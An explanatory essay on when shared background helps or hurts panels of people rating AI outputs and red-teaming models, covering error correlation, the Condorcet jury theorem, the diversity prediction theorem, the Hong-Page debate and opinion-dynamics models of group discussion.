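# When shared background helps or hurts groups of people judging AI outputs

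## What panels of AI raters do and how raters can be alike

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, and at that stage it reproduces the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. AI companies rely in part on people who judge the model's outputs, both to turn it into a usable assistant and to find out whether it is fit for release. These raters include crowdworkers on data-labelling platforms, screened specialists and the company's own employees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the tasks of its crowdworkers as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

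Preference selection and safety evaluation are forms of rating. Raters label, score or compare outputs, and somebody then combines several raters' judgments into one. The raters who judge one item form a panel. Adversarial testing is usually called red teaming, and a red team searches for inputs that make the model fail or cause harm. A company draws its panels and red teams from a larger group of people, called its pool.

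The members of a panel or red team may be alike in age, nationality, field of study, values, or the tools they use. This can help, for instance because people who understand a task the same way apply the same standard to it, but it can also hurt because people who think alike may all make the same mistake.

### From five opinions to one training signal

Panels are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. People first rank outputs. Developers then combine the rankings, use the result to build a "reward model" that can score any output, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

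Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and the model generates two answers. Answer A is short and friendly and amounts to a plain yes. Answer B is longer and duller, but it warns that the combination can strain the kidneys and make lisinopril less effective, and it advises asking a pharmacist. B gives the better medical advice. Anthropic says its reviewers weigh quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. In this invented case, three of five raters find A more helpful, while the other two notice the danger and choose B.

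Raters often record how strongly they prefer one output over another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale in some early projects that did not allow ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

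The developers now have to combine five judgments. They can take the majority, in which case A wins, or keep the share of votes, in which case A gets 0.6. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the share of votes. Its panels are small. One of its datasets has three to five raters per pair, and another has a single rater for most comparisons.

Training the reward model on the majority vote rather than the share of votes changes the scores it learns. Reward models usually take the Bradley-Terry form, in which each output has a score s and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)). If developers train on the share of 0.6, this item pulls the gap s_A − s_B towards ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is a mild preference. If they record only that A won, the label omits the two raters who spotted the kidney problem, and the item keeps pushing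 the gap wider, held back only by other items and the limits of the training procedure.

In the last step, the language model shifts a little towards answers like A, including on questions that no rater saw. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer in such data is the better of those on offer and need not be correct.

RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Developers also train models on worked examples and on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI systems supply some of the preference judgments, and according to Lambert, nobody has published the exact balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models. Human panels still matter partly because developers test AI judges against them. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that an automated judge's reported rate of agreement with humans partly reflects which humans were hired.

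Red teaming, by contrast, is a search through every possible combination of text, which a practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) called "a very hard exploration problem". Companies divide this search between people and machines. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had expert humans and external testers try a diverse set of approaches. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Red teamers only need to show that an attack works, so colleagues don't have to agree in advance that it is promising.

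### Four kinds of likeness

The three raters who preferred the friendly but dangerous answer may be alike in any of four ways. They may be demographically similar, if all of them are under thirty and have never taken a blood-pressure tablet. They may have similar information, if none has any medical training. They may share a value, such as a preference for directness over caution. Or the job may have made them alike, because the guidelines told everyone to favour short answers or because everyone checked the claim with the same search tool and read the same poor page. The votes would look identical in all four cases, but the remedies differ, so recruiting older raters would not help if the guidelines were the problem.

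Raters who are alike in one way often differ in another. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. A company could mix such a team by age, sex and nationality, but if it recruited everyone from the same engineering departments, the same gaps would remain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports preferences collected from 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. These raters all did the same job on one labelling platform, with one set of instructions. The instructions told them to give their own opinions and disregard what the company might value, which encouraged them to express differences in values.

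People sometimes judge alike for reasons that no questionnaire would pick up. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports on five annotators who worked in changing teams to find arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the same task and guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.218 in one batch of texts to 0.753 in another, mainly because of who was on the team rather than what the texts contained. Five annotators are too few to show what makes two people converge, but the results do show that an agreement score can depend on the team as much as on the task.

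### Agreement and accuracy

Two raters can come from quite different groups and still make the same mistakes. The invented table below shows four people judging whether six claims in a model's output are true. Each person has one weak subject.

| Rater | Code 1 | Code 2 | Tax 1 | Tax 2 | Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 25, Lisbon | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
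| Bill, 61, Ohio | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Carla, 26, Lisbon | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Dulce, 24, Lisbon | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Each of the four raters judges four of the six claims correctly. Ana and Bill differ in age, sex and country, but they agree on every claim, including the two they both get wrong. A panel of Ana, Bill and Carla, deciding by majority, scores four out of six, which is no better than any member alone. If Dulce replaces Bill, the panel consists of three women in their mid-twenties from one city. Any two of them agree on only two of the six claims, but their majority is right every time because no two of them are wrong about the same claim.

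These panels differ in error correlation, the degree to which raters are wrong on the same items, usually written rho. For Ana and Bill rho is 1, and for Ana and Carla it is −0.5. The higher rho is, the less an extra rater adds. Real panels are never this neat, and the table shows only that demographic similarity and shared error don't always go together. Much of the dispute about diverse panels is over how often the two diverge, which is an empirical question.

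The table also shows why a company cannot infer accuracy from agreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this point using a distinction from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Agreement between raters is a sign of reliability only, since they may all misread the concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

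Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. One interviewee had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team had trouble agreeing when it coded sentence by sentence, because speakers kept interrupting each other, so it switched to coding whole exchanges, expecting agreement to rise. But a stereotype that a lawyer repeated several times in one exchange now counted only once, and the researcher pointed out that the repetition affects the people who hear it. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they pursued it anyway because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept the data.

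Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. According to Harvey and colleagues, labels can go wrong because a rater ignores the instructions, the instructions are unclear, the item lacks the information needed to decide, the answer depends on personal values, or the wrong sort of person does the rating. Retraining the raters fixes the first problem but not the second.

Jha's study gives the most direct evidence that unanimity can mislead. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison between model answers. Jha kept the 2,885 of 10,461 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. On 9.2 per cent of these, the crowdworkers chose one answer and the experts chose the other. If those items have a correct answer, one pair was wrong each time, though the data don't show which. But there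 may be no correct answer, since a preference between two answers can be a matter of taste. Jha regards 9.2 per cent as a floor, since items on which the members of each pair agree are likely to be easier.

A disagreement of that size did not change the ranking of the six models in the data. Crowd and expert labels put them in the same order because the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. Jha calculates that with ten models spread over the same range, a change of pool would move at least one of them in the ranking with a probability of 0.86. A reward model is probably more exposed to these differences because it learns from separate items rather than averages, though Jha did not test this.

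### What counts as good judgment

So far, "right" has meant "true". But much of what raters judge has no true answer, or has a right answer only by somebody's standard. Examples include whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, and whether it is offensive to quote the crude words of a popular song. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear whose standard they want raters to apply, and distinguishes three roles a rater may have.

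A rater may *extend the designers' judgment* to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. Good judgment means answering as the designers would, and the designers may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Coyne puts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this class, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Tone suits this role because a company may decide how its product should sound. Being like the designers is an advantage here, and Coyne would expect the pool to lean towards people who are demographically similar to them, but only so far as demographic traits predict judgments. A rater from a very different background who has thoroughly absorbed the guidelines would do the job just as well.

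A rater may instead *give evidence* that the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. On a factual question, such as the ibuprofen question above, good judgment means getting the fact right. Developers should look for raters with relevant knowledge, and they have reason to want raters who tend not to make the same mistakes. When the fact is whether an output would harm someone, Coyne draws on the philosophical view that people in a given social position often notice harms that outsiders miss. This view supports including a wide range of raters, whatever each group's share of the population. When the question is what a community thinks, as with the song, the panel works like an opinion poll. It should match the community's proportions, and agreement among its raters is not a measure of its quality. If opinion splits 60 to 40, that split is what the developers set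 out to measure, and a majority vote would discard it.

The third role is *authority*. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but the public arguably deserves a say in whether a widely used product should take a position on it. Raters in this role resemble a small legislature, and good judgment means a reasonable decision by people with the standing to make it. Their decision is binding because of that standing, which comes from random and representative selection together with the company's consent, though Coyne admits companies seldom state their consent. To the objection that raters who answer to a company can hardly have authority over it, Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance from them, and that a company could do the same. The arrangement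 would fail if raters were removed for disagreeing with the designers.

A panel can serve as both evidence and authority. A jury, for example, arguably earns obedience both because it tends to find the truth and because its members are chosen at random. A panel cannot combine extension with authority, since raters chosen to echo the designers do not represent anybody else. When instructions don't specify a role, raters may each pick their own. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own convictions. Some of the low agreement in such data may come from raters answering different questions.

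### Separate or joint judgment, and votes or finds

Whether likeness helps a group also depends on when its members hear from one another. In the human evaluation for *SIPO* (2025), a method for training image generators, twelve people compared 200 pairs of outputs without discussion. The researchers divided them into three groups of four, took a majority within each group and then a majority of the groups. Under this rule, group votes of 3–1, 3–1 and 0–4 make the first output the winner, although the twelve people split evenly. *EditScore* (2025), a paper on image editing, used pairs of experts who discussed their judgments. On one criterion, the rate at which annotators fully converged rose by 12.12 per cent. The researchers took this as a reduction in noise, and it may have been, but the rate would also rise if the more confident expert simply persuaded the other. Raters who judge separately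 can share only the errors they bring with them or those the task causes, while discussion lets them correct one another's errors but can also spread errors between them.

Rating panels and red teams also differ in what happens when only one member finds a problem. If one rater in ten sees that an answer is dangerous, a majority vote overrides the warning. If one red-teamer in ten finds a prompt that makes the model give dangerous answers, the team has succeeded, even if the other nine find nothing. A rating panel therefore needs most of its members to be right on each item, while a red team needs at least one member to try the right prompt. Ten red-teamers who would all try the same prompts will find little more than one would. Developers can also apply the red team's rule to a panel, for example by sending any output that a single rater flags to a specialist. This would catch more dangerous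 answers but also raise more false alarms.

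## The mathematics of combining separate judgments

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote will be right. His jury theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same probability p, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that they are independent, so each voter is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the others are. With an odd number of such voters, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

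If raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is correct 78.4 per cent of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3 per cent) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent). The same calculation gives 90.1 per cent for nine raters, where at least five must be right, and 98 per cent for twenty-five. Larger panels are more accurate, even though the individual raters are no better at the task, because independent mistakes seldom coincide on one item often enough to form a majority.

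The theorem also implies that when each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of a nine-person panel is right only 27 per cent of the time. People without medical training could easily be in this position on a question about drug interactions. *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) shows how strongly the theorem depends on the assumption that p exceeds one half. If independent voters' probabilities of being right come from a distribution centred on one half, the chance that a growing crowd converges on the correct answer is zero. A company therefore needs some evidence that its raters are right more than half the time on the kind of item in question before it relies on their number.

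Real raters are not equally able, but this matters less. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) collects later versions of the theorem, which hold as long as the raters' average probability of being right stays above one half by a fixed margin. For a given average, a panel of unequal raters does better than a panel of equals. Arrhenius and Markström warn against reading this as a benefit of diversity. Three independent raters with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average as three at 0.7, and their majority is always right, but only because two of them are infallible.

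How much each vote should count depends on the voter's ability. Romaniega Sancho describes five independent voters, two experts who are right 90 per cent of the time and three others who are right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is less often than either expert alone. If each expert's vote counts three times as much as each of the others', accuracy rises to 92.7 per cent, because the weaker three now decide the result only when the experts disagree.

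### Correlated errors and the effective number of raters

Raters can violate the independence assumption without speaking to one another. Suppose one item in six contains a trap, and each rater judges those items correctly 20 per cent of the time and the rest correctly 80 per cent of the time, for an overall accuracy of 70 per cent. The majority of a nine-rater panel will then be correct 82 per cent of the time, rather than the 90 per cent expected if their judgments were independent. No panel, however large, will do better than 83.3 per cent, the share of items without a trap. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reach a similar conclusion about crowds in general. Replacing independence with premises they find easier to defend, they prove that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

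Error correlation, or rho, puts a number on the problem. Score each judgment 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single judgment then has a variance of p(1 − p). If every pair of raters has the same correlation, the share of correct votes in a panel of n has the variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) rho) / n.

For m independent raters the variance is simply p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent raters who would be as precise as the actual panel:

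effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) rho).

Statisticians call the denominator the Kish design effect and use it to correct surveys in which people from the same cluster, such as a village, tend to answer alike.

In the earlier example, Ana and Bill had a rho of 1, so they count as 2 / (1 + 1), or one rater. For Ana, Carla and Dulce, rho was −0.5 for each pair, so the denominator is zero and the effective number is infinite. This only means that the number of correct votes never varied, since two of the three were correct on every claim.

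Nine raters with a rho of 0.3 count as 9 / 3.4, or about 2.6, independent raters. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 / rho, so a panel with this correlation can never equal more than about 3.3 independent raters. Going from nine raters to 900 would add the equivalent of about 0.7 independent raters.

A normal approximation converts the effective number into an accuracy. It treats the share of correct votes as normally distributed with mean p and the variance given above, and the accuracy is the probability that this share exceeds one half. For nine raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a rho of 0.3, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.21 / 2.65, or 0.28. The mean is 0.2 above one half, which is 0.71 standard deviations, so the majority is right 76 per cent of the time. Nine independent raters gained 20 percentage points over a single rater, and correlation reduces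 that gain by 14 points.

AI judges can have an even lower ceiling. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), copies of one small language model answered hard multiple-choice questions. Their agreement before they saw one another's answers, converted to the scale of rho, was about 0.97. At that level, thirty copies are worth about as much as one. The measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it isn't strictly an error correlation. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing models from different families raised the ceiling.

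The normal approximation only estimates the probability of a correct majority, but in 1992 K. K. Ladha proved a lower bound on it for correlated votes. As Arrhenius and Markström present the result, the probability is at least d² / (V + d²), where d is the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half the panel, and V is the variance of the number of correct votes, including the effect of correlations. As the panel grows, this bound approaches 1 if the average correlation between pairs falls towards zero, as in Condorcet's theorem, but levels off below 1 if the correlation stays at a fixed positive level.

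Negative correlation between raters' errors is better than independence. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a bare majority is right every time, with every possible bare majority equally likely. In a panel of nine, five raters are right on each item, so the majority verdict is always correct even though each rater is right only 56 per cent of the time.

Ladha's guarantee is weak, however. For nine independent raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, it guarantees only that the majority will be right at least 63 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 90. With a rho of 0.3, the guaranteed minimum falls to 34 per cent. It has to be this low because it is calculated using only the correlations between pairs of raters, which don't determine how often five or more will be wrong together.

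### Accuracy against correlation

A company that recruits for accuracy may end up with raters who make the same mistakes, for example because all the high-scoring applicants had the same training. In an invented example, the members of a similar panel are each right 80 per cent of the time, with a rho of 0.3, and the members of a mixed panel are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a rho of 0.05. Only experiments can show how much any particular kind of likeness raises rho. The normal approximation gives the following results for the two panels.

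| Raters | Similar panel: effective number | Similar panel: majority right | Mixed panel: effective number | Mixed panel: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 85% | 2.7 | 76% |
| 9 | 2.6 | 89% | 6.4 | 87% |
| 25 | 3.0 | 90% | 11.4 | 93% |

With three raters, independence adds little, and the similar panel is clearly more accurate because its members are individually better. The mixed panel overtakes it at about 14 raters. Beyond that, the similar panel barely improves, because its accuracy levels off at 91 per cent, while the mixed panel can reach 97. Preference data for RLHF often has five raters per item or fewer, and at that size a company with these two pools should choose the similar one.

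The approximation ignores the fact that votes come in whole numbers and how larger groups of raters err together. Calculating exact results for two models with the same accuracies and the same rho shows how much this matters. In the first model, items vary in difficulty, so each has its own probability of being judged correctly by a rater. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In the second model, raters all give the same answer on a fraction of items equal to rho, as if they had copied one member, and judge independently on the rest.

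| Raters | Varying difficulty: similar | Varying difficulty: mixed | Occasional copying: similar | Occasional copying: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.6% | 77.2% | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 86.1% | 85.9% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| 25 | 87.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

In both models, as in the approximation, the similar panel wins with three raters and loses with 25. With nine, its lead could be anything from a fraction of a point to more than three points, so the two-point lead in the first table is unreliable. The accuracy of a single panel is even less certain. The original nine raters, each 70 per cent accurate with a rho of 0.3, are 76 per cent accurate as a panel if difficulty varies and 84 per cent accurate if they occasionally copy.

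Both tables also compare panels of equal size, whereas a company usually has a fixed budget. Arrhenius and Markström consider a fixed amount of working time, which one person can use alone or three people can split. Suppose that accuracy starts at 50 per cent and rises in proportion to the time spent. If one rater could reach 80 per cent, three raters with a third of the time each would reach 60 per cent, and their majority would be right 65 per cent of the time. In this model, three people are more accurate than one only if each learns more than twice as fast as the single rater. The assumption of steady improvement favours the single rater, since in practice a rater probably learns less in the tenth minute on an item than in the first.

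### Averaging scores

When raters give a numerical score, the panel usually takes the average, and an exact identity replaces the jury theorem. Let t be the true value, s the score of one rater and c the average of all the scores. Each rater's error splits into two parts:

s − t = (s − c) + (c − t).

Square both sides and average over the raters. The cross term, 2(s − c)(c − t), averages to zero, because deviations from an average always cancel out. This leaves the average of (s − t)² equal to the average of (s − c)² plus (c − t)², or, after rearranging:

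crowd error = average individual error − variance of the estimates.

When a panel's judgment is the average of its members' ratings, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their ratings. This identity, which the economist Scott Page popularized as the diversity prediction theorem, holds for any set of numbers, whatever the raters' ability and however correlated their errors. Because variance is never negative, the panel's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members.

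Despite the minus sign, adding variety to a panel does not necessarily lower its error. The two quantities on the right depend on the same scores, so changing the raters usually changes both. In this invented example, three panels each score an answer whose true quality is 6 out of 10.

| Scores | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
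| 4, 6, 7 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 0.11 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 4.00 |

The second panel replaces a score of 8 with a score of 4. Both scores are two points off, so individual error stays the same. The crowd error falls because the new rater errs in the opposite direction. The third panel has the most variance but is by far the worst, because its members err further in the same direction as the first panel.

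Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that Page himself drew the wrong conclusion when he told students in a lecture that a crowd makes a large error only if its members are both mistaken and alike. A large crowd error only requires individual error to exceed the variance by a wide margin, and both can be large. Page is more careful in a passage from *The Diversity Bonus* that Romaniega quotes, where he says that choosing the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

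Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, examined 3,053 surveys in which economists forecast US growth, unemployment, inflation and housing starts. In all six series of surveys, the average forecast tended to have a larger squared error when the individual forecasts varied more, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.80. This doesn't show that recruiting a more varied set of economists would have made the forecasts worse, because Nash compared different occasions rather than different panels on the same occasion. In five of the six series, the forecasts also varied more when the economy was in an unusual state, which is when forecasting is hardest. The results do mean that a wide spread of scores doesn't indicate that their average is trustworthy.

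Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, cites simulations by Keuschnigg and Ganser (2017) in which diversity mattered mainly when groups averaged predictions, and much less when they voted among a few options. One reason is probably that a score that is too high can offset one that is too low, whereas wrong votes between two options all go to the same option.

### Does diversity beat ability?

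The best-known argument for mixed groups is about searching for a solution. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver had an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11). From its current point, it checked the point each step ahead in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. Group members took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value.

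Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers and compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so they got stuck in the same places. The random group's lead halved to about one point in groups of 20, and grew to about two and a half when steps could be up to 20 places long. Hong and Page wrote that "diversity trumps ability," but their solvers differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3.

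They added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, that for every solution except the best at least one solver can find an improvement, and that one solver is the best on average. Under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group is certain to outperform a group of the individually best solvers.

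The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She points out that the theorem is false as stated, because a solver could move between two solutions of equal value without improving anything. Requiring all values to differ repairs it. Her more serious complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly turn up all six, and by assumption the six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will turn up the best solver far more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with a single member of it. It has no bearing on hiring, because job applicants are not identical copies of one another.

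Thompson also reran the simulation and reproduced its result, but she argued that Hong and Page had misread it. They measured diversity by counting the positions in which two solvers' lists differed. Groups she assembled to have the highest possible score on this measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

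Defenders have answered some of these objections. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) treats the problem of equal values as easy to fix and reports that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which undercuts the randomness objection. Duijf considers that objection settled. Singer has proposed replacing Hong and Page's measure with coverage, which is how much of the range of possible steps a group's members can take between them. The charge of triviality is harder to dismiss. Grim and colleagues treat the simulation rather than the theorem as the main support for the claim, and Romaniega shows that the theorem's assumptions already guarantee that a large enough random group will unanimously reach the best solution.

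Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. In this theorem, members of a group can undo one another's changes. The diverse group includes one solver who makes things worse at a single point, which is enough to make the group lose. But nobody in the able group ever makes things worse, so this theorem's conclusion, too, is roughly built into its assumptions.

Comparing the groups on different kinds of problem is a more informative test. Grim and colleagues first repeated the original simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and nine randomly chosen solvers beat the nine best on 97.6 per cent of them. But the best solvers on one landscape had no advantage on the next, because the values were completely random and those solvers had merely been the luckiest. When neighbouring points had similar values, success on one landscape carried over to others like it, and groups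 of the best solvers typically outperformed more diverse ones. The outcome also depended on how the members worked together and how many search methods were available.

Rating usually resembles the second kind of problem. A pharmacist who spots a false claim about ibuprofen will probably also spot one about aspirin. The simulation also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution as soon as one member finds it. That is roughly true of a red team, whose members can see whether an attack has worked, but not of a panel trying to establish which of two answers is correct. According to Duijf, John Weymark proved in 2015 that these models don't apply when there are only two options. In Duijf's simulations with ten options, diverse and expert teams did equally well.

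Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, an article from Cambridge University Press, carries the claim over to voting. Voters choose among several options, and an outside "opinion leader" endorses some of them. Each voter copies the leader with probability f and otherwise votes on private judgment. Let D be the margin by which an average voter, left alone, is more likely to support the correct option than any wrong one. Karge calls a group more diverse if its f is lower and more competent if its D is higher. Starting from the same f and D, a group that lowers f by e does better than one that raises D by g when

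e ≥ g(1 − f) / (1 + D).

Suppose voters choose between two options, are right 75 per cent of the time when left alone, so that D is 0.5, and copy the leader 20 per cent of the time. Raising their private accuracy to 80 per cent increases D by 0.1. By Karge's formula, cutting the copying rate to 14.7 per cent would raise the group's guaranteed minimum accuracy as much as that gain in skill would. A small gain in independence can therefore offset a fair gain in skill. But the minimum is calculated for a leader who may endorse only wrong options, and a group with a higher minimum is not necessarily more accurate. The formula also doesn't account for age, nationality or training, since Karge defines diversity as not copying the leader.

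The formula doesn't include panel size, although size determined whether the similar or mixed panel did better above. In Karge's model, both groups approach perfect accuracy as they grow, provided that f stays below D / (1 + D), which is one third in this example. Even when the leader is wrong, a voter who copies 20 per cent of the time still votes correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent, so the majority of a large enough panel will be right. The majority's accuracy can therefore keep rising towards 100 per cent even though correlation limits the effective number of votes. On the trap items described earlier, each rater was right only 20 per cent of the time, so adding raters made the majority more likely to be wrong. A shared influence therefore limits a large panel only on items where it leaves the average rater more likely to be wrong than right. Two pools with the same average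 rho can have very different numbers of such items.

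## Simulations of groups whose members talk mainly to their own kind

Raters on a panel sometimes discuss an item before judging it, and red-teamers tell each other what they have tried. In such groups, people tend to talk to and learn from others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. A mixed panel may therefore act like two panels for much of its discussion. Much of the work on whether this helps or hurts uses simulations, because it is hard to vary who talks to whom in a real group while keeping everything else fixed.

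### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest model of discussion in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number. In every round, everyone replaces their number with a weighted average of all the current numbers, including their own. The weights represent how much attention each person gives to each of the others, and stay the same throughout.

Suppose four raters are scoring an answer out of 10. Two are nurses, who start at 9 and 7, and two are programmers, who start at 3 and 1. Each rater gives 40 per cent of the weight to their own score, 40 per cent to their fellow professional's, and 10 per cent to each of the other two. After one round, both nurses are at 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1, or 6.8, and both programmers are at 3.2. After two rounds the pairs are at 6.1 and 3.9, and they eventually converge on 5. The members of each pair agree after one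 round, and the later rounds only narrow the gap between the pairs.

Golub and Jackson (2011), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, showed that the gap between two groups is multiplied each round by the same factor, h, which is their measure of homophily. For two groups of equal size, h is the share of attention that people give their own group minus the share they give the other, which in this example is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The initial gap of six points falls below half a point after five rounds. If the raters gave the other profession 10 per cent of their attention instead of 20, this would take 12 rounds, and at 5 per cent it would take 24. If they gave it none, the nurses would stay at 8 and the programmers at 2.

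In a large network of n people, the time to reach consensus is roughly log(n) / log(1/h), so adding people slows agreement only a little. Giving everyone more contacts doesn't speed it up if the new contacts are split between the groups in the same proportions as the old ones. Golub and Jackson contrast this with a rumour, which people pass on after hearing it once. A rumour travels faster when people have more contacts, and homophily hardly slows it. News of a working jailbreak probably spreads through a red team more like a rumour than like an opinion.

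In the example, homophily delays agreement but doesn't change the score the raters agree on. That score is 5, the plain average of the four starting scores, which the developers could have calculated without any discussion. By the identity for averaged scores given earlier, this kind of discussion lowers the raters' average individual error and the variance of their scores by the same amount, so the panel's error doesn't change. If some raters have more contacts than others, their starting scores get more weight in the final score, whether or not they are better judges.

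Talking mainly to one's own kind can do more damage when a group votes before it has finished talking. Golub and Jackson analyse a large society in which most people start with correct information, but those people are concentrated in a minority group. Suppose a crowd of raters is judging whether an answer is safe. Sixty per cent belong to group A, where 40 per cent start out right, and the rest belong to group B, where 90 per cent start out right. If they vote at once, the correct verdict wins by 60 to 40. Now suppose the members of A give 8 per cent of their attention to B, and the members of B give 12 per cent of theirs to A. After one round of discussion, the average member of A gives the correct verdict a probability of only 0.92 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.9, or 44 per cent, so all of A votes the wrong way and outvotes B. The majority doesn't return to the correct verdict until the fourth round.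 If the two groups had mixed freely, everyone would have voted correctly after the first. A company whose raters talk mostly within their own groups should therefore collect votes either before the discussion or well after it starts.

### Groups that split for good

In DeGroot's model, two groups reach agreement as long as each pays some attention to the other. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), Hegselmann and Krause studied a version in which people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Everyone has the same tolerance, and in each round each person adopts the plain average of all the opinions within it.

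If the nurses and programmers have a tolerance of three points, the nurses at 9 and 7 average each other's scores and move to 8, and the programmers at 3 and 1 move to 2. Neither pair listens to the other, because even the closest two scores, 7 and 3, are four points apart. This leaves the pairs six points apart, and Hegselmann and Krause report that such a split is permanent in this model.

They also ran the model with 625 opinions scattered at random between 0 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.01, the group ended up with 38 separate opinions. At 0.15 it formed two camps, and at 0.25 it reached consensus. Camps form because people at the extremes can only be pulled inwards. Opinions bunch up a little way in from each end, and the bunches attract people from the middle until the middle is empty.

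The model has no correct answer, so it can't show whether a panel that splits is worse than one that agrees. But it suggests that discussion is a bad idea when developers want to know what a community thinks. In all three runs, hundreds of different opinions shrank to a few dozen at most, so the developers would have lost the spread of views they were trying to measure.

### When delay uncovers the best option

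People in a real discussion also give reasons, and a reason that only one person knows can change everybody's mind. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold. *Talk Less to Strangers* (2024), a simulation study from the University of Groningen, combines a hidden profile with homophily.

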